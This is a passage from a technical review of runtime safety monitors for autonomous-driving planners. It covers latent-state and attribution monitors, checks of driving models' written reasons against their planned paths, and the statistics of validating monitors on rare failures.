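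The main external baseline was plan consistency, a signal based on changes in recent plans and controls. Kuhn used a similar signal on BMW's test cars. SRP was trained on labelled failures and this baseline was not, so the researchers also trained a classifier on the plan-consistency measurements. The last two columns show the share of failures that SRP and the untrained baseline caught with thresholds chosen beforehand on other routes.

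| Planner | SRP AUROC | Plan consistency AUROC | Trained plan consistency AUROC | Failures caught by SRP | Failures caught by plan consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 0.833 | 0.715 | 0.791 | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| UniAD | 0.868 | 0.751 | 0.749 | 76.5% | 55.7% |
| VAD | 0.853 | 0.810 | 0.790 | 81.2% | 69.8% |

On DriveTransformer, training the plan-consistency baseline closed about two-thirds of its AUROC gap to SRP. The rest of the gap may have come from SRP's extra labels, which gave the type of each failure as well as whether one occurred. Without the failure-type labels, SRP's AUROC was 0.793, almost the same as the trained baseline's. On UniAD, SRP's lead was much larger, and training the baseline didn't reduce it.

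On DriveTransformer, plan consistency caught more failures than SRP, despite having a lower AUROC and flagging only 13% of the moments before failures, compared with SRP's 26%. This is possible because AUROC is calculated over moments, while the last two columns count whole failures. Suppose two crashes each have 40 moments of possible warning. A monitor that flags all 40 before the first crash and none before the second catches half of the moments but only one crash. A monitor that flags five before each crash catches an eighth of the moments but both crashes.

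But the 60.1% is hard to reconcile with another published result. When the researchers chose thresholds on the test routes, allowing a false positive rate of up to 5%, plan consistency caught only 50.5% of the failures, about the same as SRP's 49.7%. The 60.1% came with a false positive rate of 4.3%, which implies a stricter threshold. A stricter threshold cannot catch more failures if the scores are the same, so the two figures may come from different runs, or one may be wrong. The test set also had only 44 routes, with at most one counted failure each, so the gap between 60.1% and 43.7% amounts to about seven failures.

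The researchers never combined SRP with an external monitor, so they have not shown that it would add anything to one. The two seem likely to use some of the same information. Retraining SRP without the part of the representation that describes the car itself lowered the AUROC from 0.833 to 0.784, more than leaving out either of the other two parts. That part includes the car's motion or planning state, much of which an external monitor could get from the speed and the planned path.

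### RiskMonitor and the value of explicit geometry

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether outputs improve a monitor that already has internal information, in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. The first version of their RiskMonitor uses the latent representations of the car's plan and of nearby road users. The second adds the distances between the planned path and the planner's forecasts of where those road users will go. The baseline was a simple rule that checks whether the planned path and the forecasts overlap.

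On nuScenes, the researchers defined a failure as a plan that came within a metre of another road user.

| Planner | Overlap rule | Internal information | Internal information and forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.903 |
| VAD | 0.716 | 0.851 | 0.907 |
| GenAD | 0.769 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| SparseDrive | 0.778 | 0.876 | 0.908 |

Adding the forecasts improved the AUROC on all four planners by more than chance could explain. The planner had computed those forecasts from the same internal information, so the benefit came from making the distances explicit. The comparison with the overlap rule is less informative because the rule scores every plan without an overlap as zero and so can't rank those plans by risk. A monitor trained on the forecasts alone could rank them, but the researchers did not test one.

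The best argument for internal access is that it helps identify collisions involving road users that the planner fails to detect. No forecast exists for these road users, who were involved in 11% to 21% of the collisions. The internal version of the monitor still ranked these collisions well above safe plans, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.89. It was less useful as an alarm, catching only 13% to 52% of them at a false positive rate of 10%.

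Xiong and colleagues also let the monitors brake the car in closed-loop simulation. Without a monitor, UniAD collided in 64% of runs. The collision rate fell to 33% with the overlap rule, 27% with the internal version and 24% with the version that used both kinds of information. Every scenario was dangerous by design, so the test barely penalised needless braking. On ordinary recorded driving, the best version caught only 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes when its threshold allowed one false alarm every two minutes.

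### Why the studies seem to disagree

All three studies tested VAD, but they compared different things.

| | Advani and colleagues | Liang and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Large errors, low clearance, contact with the road boundary | Collisions, traffic violations, leaving the route | Plans within 1 m of a road user |
| Test of VAD | Open-loop | Closed-loop | Open-loop |
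| External baseline | Trained on path, ego state and command | Mainly changes between plans | Overlap rule |
| Added internal information to the baseline? | Yes | No | No |

Much of the disagreement could come from the baselines. SRP outperformed plan consistency, but that baseline misses steady mistakes, such as a plan that is much too fast for a bend. Training the audit's 24-number monitor on Bench2Drive might close the remaining gap, but nobody has done this.

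The internal monitors also differed in quality. In the audit, the internal monitor for VAD had an AUROC of 0.705 for detecting plans that came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian. RiskMonitor's internal version reached 0.851 for a similar failure, with the same planner and dataset. RiskMonitor's definition of failure also includes other objects and uses simpler boxes around them, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the audit's small networks did not extract some of the information about collisions in VAD's latent representation. Advani and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate monitors might give a different result.

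Internal access could also matter in closed-loop driving, where a failure can build up over several seconds and the latent representation might show this before the path does. The evidence against internal access is therefore fairly strong for ADE on recorded driving, but the question is still open for collisions, especially in closed-loop driving.

Internal access could help engineers decide what to fix, even if it doesn't improve the alarm. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that driving models often responded to a critical vehicle too late in near-collisions. When the researchers replaced the models' wrong internal predictions with correct ones, the plans often improved. The late responses also suggest a limit on internal monitors, which can't use information about a vehicle before the model has registered it.

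### The same test for attributions

There is good reason to think attributions could give a monitor information that the model's outputs don't. The planned path shows the planner's decision for one set of images, while an attribution map shows how that decision would change if part of the images were missing. A planner could brake for a pedestrian or for a billboard and output the same path, speed and command in both cases.

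Open-loop scores can't show this difference because the plans are the same. Relying on the billboard becomes a problem when the car passes another billboard, or comes to a pedestrian with no billboard nearby. A fair test of attributions therefore needs closed-loop driving as well as recorded data.

The baseline should be a trained monitor that receives the ego state, the command, the planned path, the changes between recent plans and the distances to forecast road users. A second monitor would have the same design and training data but also receive attribution statistics such as entropy, spread and the Gini coefficient. A third could receive the same statistics shuffled between moments, to check that any gain comes from their content rather than from the extra inputs.

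The comparison should be paired, with both monitors scored on the same driving. Researchers can draw whole scenes at random from the test set, with repeats, until they have as many as in the original set, then subtract the output-based monitor's AUROC from that of the monitor that looks inside the model. If they do this 2,000 times and the middle 95% of the differences are all above zero, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. They should draw whole scenes rather than single frames because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

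The room for improvement also depends on which failure the monitor predicts. The audit's external monitor already reached 0.924 for large ADE but only 0.703 for clearance, which is closer to what a safety monitor should predict.

No published study appears to have run this full test on attributions. Yang and colleagues came closest when they added their attribution statistics to measurements of the scene, including the car's speed, but they left out the planned path. Some gains were large. On held-out scenes, adding the statistics to three measurements of the visible objects raised the collision AUROC for BridgeAD from 0.605 to 0.800. But 0.605 is a weak baseline, and the audit shows that a weak baseline can easily make other information look valuable.

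Other recent work measures prediction alone. The rule-based scores of Ye and colleagues come largely from the planned path, so an external monitor might reproduce them. *OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a robot's control model attends to the right object. It stopped 87% to 100% of failed attempts and 3% to 5% of successful ones. In most of the failures it missed, the model attended to the right object but the robot mishandled it. A monitor of the robot's movements might catch some of those failures, which is a reason to test the two kinds of information together.

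Even a clear gain from attributions would have to justify the time they take to compute. The maps that Yang and colleagues used took minutes each to compute, whereas SRP's score took 2 to 6 milliseconds. Attributions would therefore have to improve on a monitor that already includes a fast reading of the latent representation, as well as on one that has only external information.

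## Can a driving model's written reasoning reveal an unsafe plan?

Unlike most planners, vision-language-action models write a short reason for each path before planning it, such as "slow down for the red traffic light ahead". A monitor can read this reason without running the model again, whereas an attribution map has to be computed by a separate procedure. The monitor can also test the claims in a written reason. In this example, it can check whether a light ahead is red and whether the planned path slows the car down, but an attribution map could show only that the light influenced the path.

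However, the written reason is not guaranteed to describe what the model relied on. In the training data that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, NVIDIA paired each reason with an explicit driving decision, included only the factors that motivate that decision, and left out events the model could not yet have seen. The model learns to write similar text, but it could do this well while computing its path in a way the text doesn't describe. Its reasons are still more closely tied to the decision than the warnings of LKAlert, which explains the behaviour of another company's lane-keeping software.

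### Is the reason itself right?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum examined 150 reasons and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model with ten billion parameters. The model drove in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives, and each path covered the next 6.4 seconds. The researchers called a reason reliable if the camera images supported every fact it cited, the manoeuvre was safe, and the facts justified the manoeuvre. They judged this without looking at the path.

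Fifty of the 150 reasons were unreliable. Of these, 43 cited something that the images did not support, such as a vehicle "directly ahead in our lane" that was in the next lane. Seven proposed an unsafe manoeuvre and six were illogical; some had two of these faults. The reasons were least reliable for some of the manoeuvres in which other traffic matters most. The researchers accepted only 16 of 42 reasons for changing lanes and three of eight for yielding, compared with 61 of 75 for keeping to a lane.

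A reason can also cite a true but irrelevant fact. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell which objects matter. In one example, a car drives through a green light past a pedestrian at a crosswalk and a parked car. The light affects the car now, the pedestrian would affect it by stepping out, and the parked car is irrelevant. The best of 13 models answered 70.6% of such questions correctly, and four scored below chance. Models that answered better did not reliably plan better paths, although a comparison of so few models could miss a moderate relationship.

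### Comparing the reason with the path

Yu, Feng and Elbaum then checked whether the path carried out the manoeuvre stated in each of the 100 reliable reasons, and found that 26 paths did not. For example, a path is inconsistent if it stays in the same lane when the stated manoeuvre is a lane change, or if it only slows the car when the stated manoeuvre is a stop.

Automatically checking a model's written reason against its planned path is difficult because the reason refers to lanes and other vehicles, while the path is a list of positions and speeds. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's written reason was "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane." The road curved to the right, so the path's sideways position differed greatly depending on which line it was measured from.

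| Measured from | Start | After 6.4 seconds | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A straight line along the car's first heading | 0 m | 6.58 m right | 6.58 m right |
| The centre of the lane | 0.96 m right | 0.54 m left | 1.50 m left |

A monitor that received only the raw positions flagged the car as going the wrong way. A second monitor that also received the positions relative to the lane correctly accepted the path.

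This lane-aware monitor starts with a detailed map and lists the routes that the car could follow from its current position. It picks the route with the smallest value of

Σ eₖ²

where eₖ is the sideways distance between point k of the path and the centre of the lane. A language model, called the judge, then reads the reason and the measurements and scores their consistency from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. One possible weakness is that a car taking the wrong exit at a junction may fit the wrong lane almost perfectly. The judge also receives the path's change of heading, which could reveal the error.

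The researchers tested four judges, whose F1 scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.62 with raw positions and from 0.65 to 0.82 with the lane measurements. The best judge, Claude Opus 5.5, caught 21 of the 26 inconsistent paths and raised four false alarms. A small model with four billion parameters scored 0.71 with the lane measurements, higher than Opus 5.5 scored without them. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new measurements, so the lane data may not account for the whole improvement.

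Some of the remaining errors came from missing information about other vehicles. For example, the small judge rejected a path because it sped up slightly, while the reason given for the path was to keep a distance from the car ahead. The judge had no information about the size of the gap.

The judges' speed is another problem, since Alpamayo 1.5 produces ten plans per second. The small judge took 30 seconds per plan, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which reached an F1 of 0.78, took nearly four seconds. Jev 1.14 returns a probability for each possible score instead of writing text. It was the only judge that came close to keeping up, at 0.1 seconds per plan, but it also had the lowest F1, 0.65.

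### Were the inconsistent paths dangerous?

The researchers separately labelled each path as unsafe if following it would create a hazard. Among the 100 paths with reliable reasons, the results were:

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent with the reason | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| Consistent with the reason | 2 | 72 | 74 |

About 27% of the inconsistent paths were unsafe, compared with 3% of the consistent ones. If consistency were unrelated to safety, a difference this large in the same direction would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 samples. The size of the difference is much less certain because there were only nine unsafe paths. The 95% confidence intervals are about 12% to 48% for inconsistent paths and under 1% to 9% for consistent ones.

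The labels add further uncertainty. One person labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently labelled only ten of them, agreeing on consistency and safety in all ten. But on a separate set of pairs from hazardous scenes, two annotators agreed on only 13 of 19 reliability labels and 14 of 18 consistency labels.

The lane-aware monitor did better than two simple monitors that ignored the written reason. One was the better of two versions of SelfOracle, which flags unusual camera images. The other raised an alarm when another road user was within about two seconds' travel.

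| Monitor | Unsafe paths caught (of 9) | Safe paths flagged (of 91) |
|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 3 | 16 |
| Two-second gap | 4 | 33 |
| Raw positions, Opus 5.5 | 5 | 28 |
| Lane-aware, Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 |

The researchers acknowledge that these baselines are weak. They did not test a trained monitor that reads the car's speed and planned path, so it is unclear whether the written reason adds anything to that information. On 15 unsafe paths chosen from the hazardous scenes, the lane-aware monitor caught seven to ten, depending on the judge, and was not clearly better than the version with raw positions. Five of the 15 paths matched their written reasons, so a consistency check had no valid basis for flagging them.

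In a car, the monitor would also have to handle unreliable reasons, which people had removed before this test. In the full set of 150 pairs, 8 of the 17 unsafe paths came with unreliable reasons. A perfect monitor that flagged every unreliable reason and every inconsistent path would have caught 15 of the 17, but it would have raised an alarm on 76 of the 150 pairs. The researchers chose the scenes for variety, so ordinary driving might produce fewer alarms. Even so, such a monitor seems better suited to selecting recordings for engineers than to triggering emergency stops.

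### When noise changes the reason

A monitor could also check whether the written reason changes when the camera image deteriorates. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) gave Alpamayo R1, an earlier version of the model, clean and altered images of 1,996 scenes. The alterations were four levels of random noise, two levels of fog, a darker image and a brighter one. They counted any change in the written reason, even a single word, as an alarm. In one case, the model stopped mentioning the vehicle ahead and wrote that nothing needed its attention.

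When the reason changed, the path changed by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when the reason stayed the same. These distances are easy to misread. They come from the formula

√(Σ |pₜ − p′ₜ|²)

where pₜ and p′ₜ are matching points on the two paths and the sum runs over all 64 points. If every point moves by 0.625 metres, the result is √(64 × 0.625²) = 5 metres. The study counts anything above 5 metres as an unsafe event, although a shift of that size might be harmless on a wide road. Under the heaviest noise, the average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 2.00 to 2.30 metres. The results therefore show how well a changed reason indicates a changed path, which is not the same as danger.

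| Noise level | Paths changed by more than 5 m | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% |
| 50 | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% |
| 70 | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% |

Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest that under severe noise the part of the model that writes text falls back on common phrases. It can keep writing that the lane is clear, in the same confident tone, while the part that plans the path responds to the damaged image. The stated reason then stays the same while the path changes, and the monitor misses the problem. This is plausible, but recall had already dropped at the second noise level and did not fall further, while the false positive rate kept rising. Precision stayed between 82% and 85% largely because changed paths became more common. At the highest noise level, a monitor that always raised an alarm would have had a precision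 of 71%.

This test cannot run in a car because it needs a clean copy of each noisy image, and a car driving through fog has only the foggy one. If the car had a clean copy, it could plan from that or compare the two paths directly, without comparing the reasons. Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose instead comparing reasons from one moment to the next, or training a small program to recognise reasons that tend to accompany bad paths, but they have not tested either idea. The first method would have to distinguish a failing camera from a traffic light that has just turned green, since both can change the reason abruptly.

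### Does the reason cause the path?

A model's written reason can match its planned path without having influenced it, because the model might have computed both separately from the same images. To test whether the reason affects the path, researchers replace the reason, keep the images the same and check whether the path changes.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 and ORION, two driving models that write reasons for their actions, in the CARLA simulator. ORION appeared more trustworthy at first. Its stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed matched its action 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the situation. For Alpamayo 1.5, the match fell to 13% at one stage of the approach to a stopped car, where it tended to brake early and then crawl while its written reasons still called for slowing down.

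The replacements contradicted that impression by showing that the text affected ORION's planned path regardless of its meaning. When the researchers gave ORION one of its own reasons for braking, taken from another moment, its planned three-second path became 0.44 metres shorter on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" over and over shortened it by 0.85 metres.

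Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of its written reasoning. On an empty road, a false reason about a pedestrian or a car shortened its planned two-second path by 0.35 or 0.39 metres, and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Reinserting the model's original reason changed nothing, so the replacement procedure did not cause these effects. When the researchers repeatedly inserted the false claim that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped for a car blocking the lane, regardless of the text. Without the false claim, it stopped every time.

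A consistency monitor would have missed the error in these crashes, because the model wrote that the car should accelerate and the car did drive on. Only checking the text against the scene could have caught it. The more strongly the written reason controls the path, the more likely a mistaken reason is to produce a matching mistaken path. In a model like ORION, a mismatch may be more informative, because it can show that two parts of the model have interpreted the scene differently.

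The size of the effect in Alpamayo 1.5 is uncertain, because the model learned from real images and CARLA's graphics may have made it rely more on text. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings instead. Rewriting the reason to state a different decision moved the path by 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase with the same meaning did. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, about five times as much. The meaning of the text therefore matters on real images too, but much less than the images do. ORION again responded more to missing or meaningless text than to changes in meaning.

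Manalu and colleagues also report that when Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning described a move to the left or right, its path ended on the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. But they appear to have measured the side from the car's starting direction instead of the lane. By that measure, the path around the trash bin would count as a contradiction, because it ended 6.58 metres to the right. The true rate of contradictions is probably lower, since a bend in the road can easily hide small movements within a lane.

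Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) found that a round of reinforcement learning often improved the paths chosen by the driving model Alpamayo, even when its written reasons stayed the same or got worse. They compared the model before and after training on 200 samples, and an annotator judged whether the reasons had changed and whether they fitted the scene. Their paper, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves the path, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose it.

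The researchers then trained a separate program, Pinocchio, to check five links between the scene, the steps of the written reasoning and the path. They used it to reward consistency while training another planner. With this reward, 61% of outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43% after training on path accuracy alone, but the average path error rose slightly, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres. In 66 scenes with artificially added hazards, the new planner responded correctly in both its reasoning and its path in about five (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5. These numbers are too small to show a real improvement. In one scene with a fallen cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down.

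Pinocchio could also work as a monitor, and it would help catch the kind of unreliable reasons that people had to remove by hand in *Drive the Thoughts*. It correctly judged whether a description fitted the scene 81% of the time, averaged over consistent and inconsistent cases, and was right about the links to the path about 90% of the time. But Foutter and colleagues warn that passing every check does not prove a reason faithful, since a model can write a consistent reason and still compute its path another way.

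### Watching the object that the words name

Another approach is to check whether the model attends to the object named in the text. *OGAM* tests this on simulated robot arms that follow written instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate". It weights the model's attention by its influence on the next action, so the result is closer to attribution than plain attention weights are. The monitor then adds up this weighted attention for the named objects, the strongest competing object, all other objects and the gripper.

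The monitor compares these four numbers over time with those from a successful run of a similar task, allowing for differences in speed. It sets its alarm threshold using successful runs only. If attention stays abnormal for three seconds, it stops the robot. In one failed attempt, attention moved from the bowl and the drawer to a plate. The monitor stopped the robot after five seconds, 15 seconds before the attempt would have ended.

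The table shows the share of failed attempts that each signal caught in four robot models, with similar rates of false stops.

| Signal | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | UniVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to all four groups | 87% | 87% | 96% | 100% |
| Attention to the named objects only | 51% | 53% | 40% | 82% |
| The robot's movements | 72% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Attention clearly outperformed movements only on OpenVLA. On OpenVLA-OFT, the difference was one failed attempt out of 15. The study did not test the two signals together.

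The method would need major changes for driving. A robot arm can repeat a task from the same starting position, but a car rarely meets the same traffic twice, so it has no obvious successful run for comparison. The monitor also cannot stop the robot during the first five seconds, a delay that would be too long for many hazards on the road.

A car's monitor could take the object's name from the written reason instead of from an instruction. If the model wrote that it was yielding to a cyclist, the monitor could hide the cyclist and check whether the path changed. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar test offline by erasing the named object from the camera images. The model's new reasons no longer mentioned the object, but its new paths did not always follow those reasons. In one scene, the reason changed from nudging right to nudging left, but the path stayed almost the same.

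## How can a monitor be tested against events that almost never happen?

Researchers usually test monitors on driving in which failures are common, because otherwise a monitor would have almost nothing to detect. On ordinary roads nearly every moment is safe, and a monitor that flags 5% of safe one-second windows gives

0.05 × 3,600 = 180 false alarms an hour

Neighbouring windows look alike, so many of these would merge into longer alarms, but even 20 an hour would be too many for anyone to act on.

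### Precision when danger is rare

Let π be the share of moments that are dangerous, r the monitor's recall and f its false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On the nuScenes planners, attribution statistics caught about 41% of the worst plans and flagged about 6.6% of the others. One plan in ten counted as among the worst, so about 41% of the alarms were right. If only one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, the same monitor has a precision of

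(0.00001 × 0.41) / (0.00001 × 0.41 + 0.99999 × 0.066) = 0.000062

or about one true alarm in 16,000. The monitor is no worse than before. Each alarm still multiplies the odds of danger by r/f, which is about six, but the odds were tiny to begin with.

For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0004%, or one false alarm in 68 hours. If the windows were independent, about 200 hours of safe driving without a false alarm would support that rate with 95% confidence, and 100 cars could drive those hours in two hours. Recall is harder to check because measuring it requires failures.

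### How many failures does a test need?

A monitor with recall r has a chance of rⁿ of catching n independent failures in a row. To show with confidence C that recall is at least r, a test needs enough failures that a worse monitor would probably have missed one:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(r)

To show at least 99% recall with 95% confidence, a monitor must catch 299 failures without a miss (ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1). If it misses one, the test needs 473 failures in total. Showing at least 90% recall with the same confidence takes only 29 failures with no misses.

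In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same formula to miles. If F is the chance of a failure in one mile, the chance of getting through a mile safely is R = 1 − F, and the number of failure-free miles needed is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no deadlier than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about (1.96 / 0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Aslam and colleagues cite a similar figure, 6.62 billion kilometres, for validating motorway driving.

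Fleets are now larger than the one in that example. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, 275 million miles takes 2.6 years and 8.8 billion takes about 85. But this calculation assumes that the software stays the same, and Waymo often changes it.

Testing a monitor is even harder, because safe miles don't help measure its recall. If deaths involving Waymo's cars occurred at the human rate, recording 299 would take 27 billion miles, or more than 260 years at two million miles a week. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so recording 299 would take just under four years. But a monitor that catches the errors behind minor injuries may miss those that cause deaths. The test also takes longer as the car becomes safer.

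*Driving to Safety* treats the car as if nobody knew anything about it except its mileage. A December 2025 message to an engineers' mailing list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, objects that no company would build a car that way. Its writer and colleagues prefer to calculate how much safe driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have. The same reasoning applies to monitors. Suppose a monitor's recall is either 99.5% or 90%, and it catches 20 failures out of 20. Engineers who started 90% sure of the higher figure should now be 98.5% sure, while those who started 50% sure should now be 88% sure. The final confidence depends heavily on the earlier evidence, so that evidence needs to be good. The writer concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

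### What can the car do with an alarm?

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough. A car travelling at speed v that takes t seconds to react and then brakes at b will stop in

d = vt + v²/2b

If the hazard is standing still, the alarm must therefore come at least t + v/(2b) seconds before the car would reach it. The table assumes the software takes half a second to react.

| Speed | Braking | Stopping distance | Lead time needed |
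|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | Hard (6 m/s²) | 22 m | 1.6 s |
| 30 mph | Gentle (3 m/s²) | 37 m | 2.7 s |
| 65 mph | Hard (6 m/s²) | 85 m | 2.9 s |
| 65 mph | Gentle (3 m/s²) | 155 m | 5.3 s |

SRP, the monitor that reads a planner's latent representation, warned of failures an average of 0.7 to 1.2 seconds ahead in simulation, depending on the planner. Liang and colleagues counted missed failures as zero in that average, so the average lead on the failures it caught was roughly 1.4 to 1.7 seconds. They also ignored anything earlier than two seconds before the failure. A lead of 1.5 seconds is nearly enough for an emergency stop at 30 mph. With the same lead at 65 mph, the car would still hit a stationary obstacle at about 50 mph, though with 41% less energy than if it had not braked.

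Asking a person for help takes longer, so it suits a car that has already stopped or one that can detect a problem from far away. A remote operator who needs ten seconds to understand the scene cannot help a car travelling at 65 mph with a hazard 85 metres ahead.

Stopping can also be unsafe. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its crash reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether a false alarm stopped the cars. A driver approaching at 65 mph needs about 114 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds.

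Engineers can put this trade-off in a simple rule. If p is the chance that an alarm is right, a response is worthwhile when

p × (harm it prevents) > (1 − p) × (harm it causes when needless)

If only one alarm in 16,000 is true, responding to it would have to prevent about 16,000 times as much harm as responding to a false one causes. Easing off the accelerator might meet that standard, but an emergency stop on a motorway would not. A sensible design would slow the car slightly at a low threshold and stop it only at a much higher one.

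A safety system can also fail by responding too weakly to a hazard it has detected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 Waymo driving systems that could slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road without stopping. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. A study that scored only the software's alarms would have counted this detection as correct.

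### Failures made on purpose

Since real failures are scarce, researchers create them, most simply by damaging the driving network or altering the weather, as in ThirdEye's simulated failures. This quickly produces hundreds of failures for testing whether a monitor can detect those particular faults. However, it does not measure how often each fault occurs on the road, which can matter more than the monitor's quality.

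Suppose a monitor catches 95% of failures caused by bad weather and 20% of those caused by misjudging other drivers. If weather causes 90% of the failures in a test and misjudgement causes the rest, the monitor's recall is 87.5%. Its recall on the road would be only 42.5% if weather caused 30% of the failures there.

Another weakness of artificial weather is that a monitor may learn to recognise the effect the programmers added. Real fog scatters light differently at different distances, and real glare can completely hide part of an image. A test with artificial fog does not show whether the monitor would react to real fog or glare.

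Recorded driving avoids that problem because the images are real. It is the best and cheapest way to measure false alarms. But human drivers rarely crash in these recordings, so researchers have to use a proxy for failure, and an open-loop test cannot show whether braking after an alarm would have helped.

Closed-loop simulation can test a monitor against rare events, but simulated scenes differ from real ones. This is a particular problem for attribution methods because their scores depend on the pixels. A planner may rely on different parts of a computer-drawn street than of a real one, which would change the attribution maps even in safe driving. One partial check is to rebuild recorded drives in the simulator and compare the monitor's scores on matching frames. If the scores differ widely when nothing is wrong, a threshold chosen in the simulator won't transfer to the road.

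### Sampling the rare events

Most simulated driving is as uneventful as real driving. Rare-event sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is how likely a situation x is on the road and q(x) is how likely it is in the simulator, the estimated failure rate over N runs is

(1/N) Σ fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

where fail(x) is 1 if the run ended in failure and 0 if not. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one real encounter out of 10,000, and the simulator makes this happen in half of its runs. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If 1,000 runs produce 50 crashes, all after cut-ins, the estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one crash in 100,000 encounters. Ordinary simulation would need about 100,000 runs to produce a single one.

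Choosing which situations to make more common is difficult because traffic involves many vehicles over many seconds. In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding simulated vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They removed uneventful moments from the training data so that learning concentrated on the critical ones. Their method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulated driving. They also tested it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. Liu and Feng (2024) argued in *Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* that the rarity of dangerous events hinders training as well as testing, because most driving data contain little information about danger.

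The method was designed to measure a car's safety, but it could also measure a monitor's recall. Researchers would add up the weights of the failures that the monitor caught and divide by the weights of all the failures. Uneven weights can make the sample much smaller than it looks. Its effective size is

(Σw)² / Σw²

If 298 failures have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the 299 failures provide only about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones. The result would depend largely on whether the monitor caught that one common type of failure.

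The answer also depends on p(x), which comes from a model of normal traffic that includes few observations of rare manoeuvres. Making other vehicles drive dangerously mainly tests how the car reacts to traffic, so it would not reveal that a network mistakes flood water for wet tarmac. The simulator also cannot sample situations that nobody put in it, such as a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck.

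### Near misses and fleet logs

Near misses in simulated driving are another source of failures. Naziri and Stocco reran such moments with small changes, and their 34,416 simulations contained more than 609 failures. They also cite an earlier tool, DriveFuzz, which found an average of 19 violations in six hours. At that rate, one computer would find 299 in about four days.

But many of these failures are variations on the same few seconds, and the formula for 299 requires independent ones. If each drive contributes m failures whose results have a correlation of c, then n failures are worth about

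n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

Suppose a test set has 300 failures, ten from each of 30 drives, and failures from the same drive have a correlation of 0.8. The set then provides about as much information as 37 independent failures. If a monitor catches all 300, the result supports a recall of at least 92%, rather than the 99% it would support if the failures were independent.

Near misses on real roads are harder to interpret, because a car that avoids a collision may have been driving well. Collisions can be ambiguous too. NHTSA is investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The collision was a failure by the usual definition, but a monitor on the driving model might have had nothing to detect until the child came into view. A monitor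 with data on school drop-off times could still have recommended a lower speed.

Fleet logs contain more driving than any simulator test, with real sensors and real traffic, but someone has to notice the failures in them. Suppose a monitor flags 60 of 100 failures, and engineers find only 20 of the 40 it missed. Its measured recall is then 60 out of 80, or 75%, although its true recall is 60%. The bias is worst if the monitor's own alarms determine which recordings the company keeps.

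An independent record of failures would let testers estimate a monitor's recall. Some US school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing their stop arms, whether or not the vehicle's software detected anything wrong. If the cameras recorded 20 violations by self-driving cars and a monitor had flagged 12 of them, its estimated recall for that kind of failure would be 60%, even if many other violations went unrecorded.

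### Results that look better than they are

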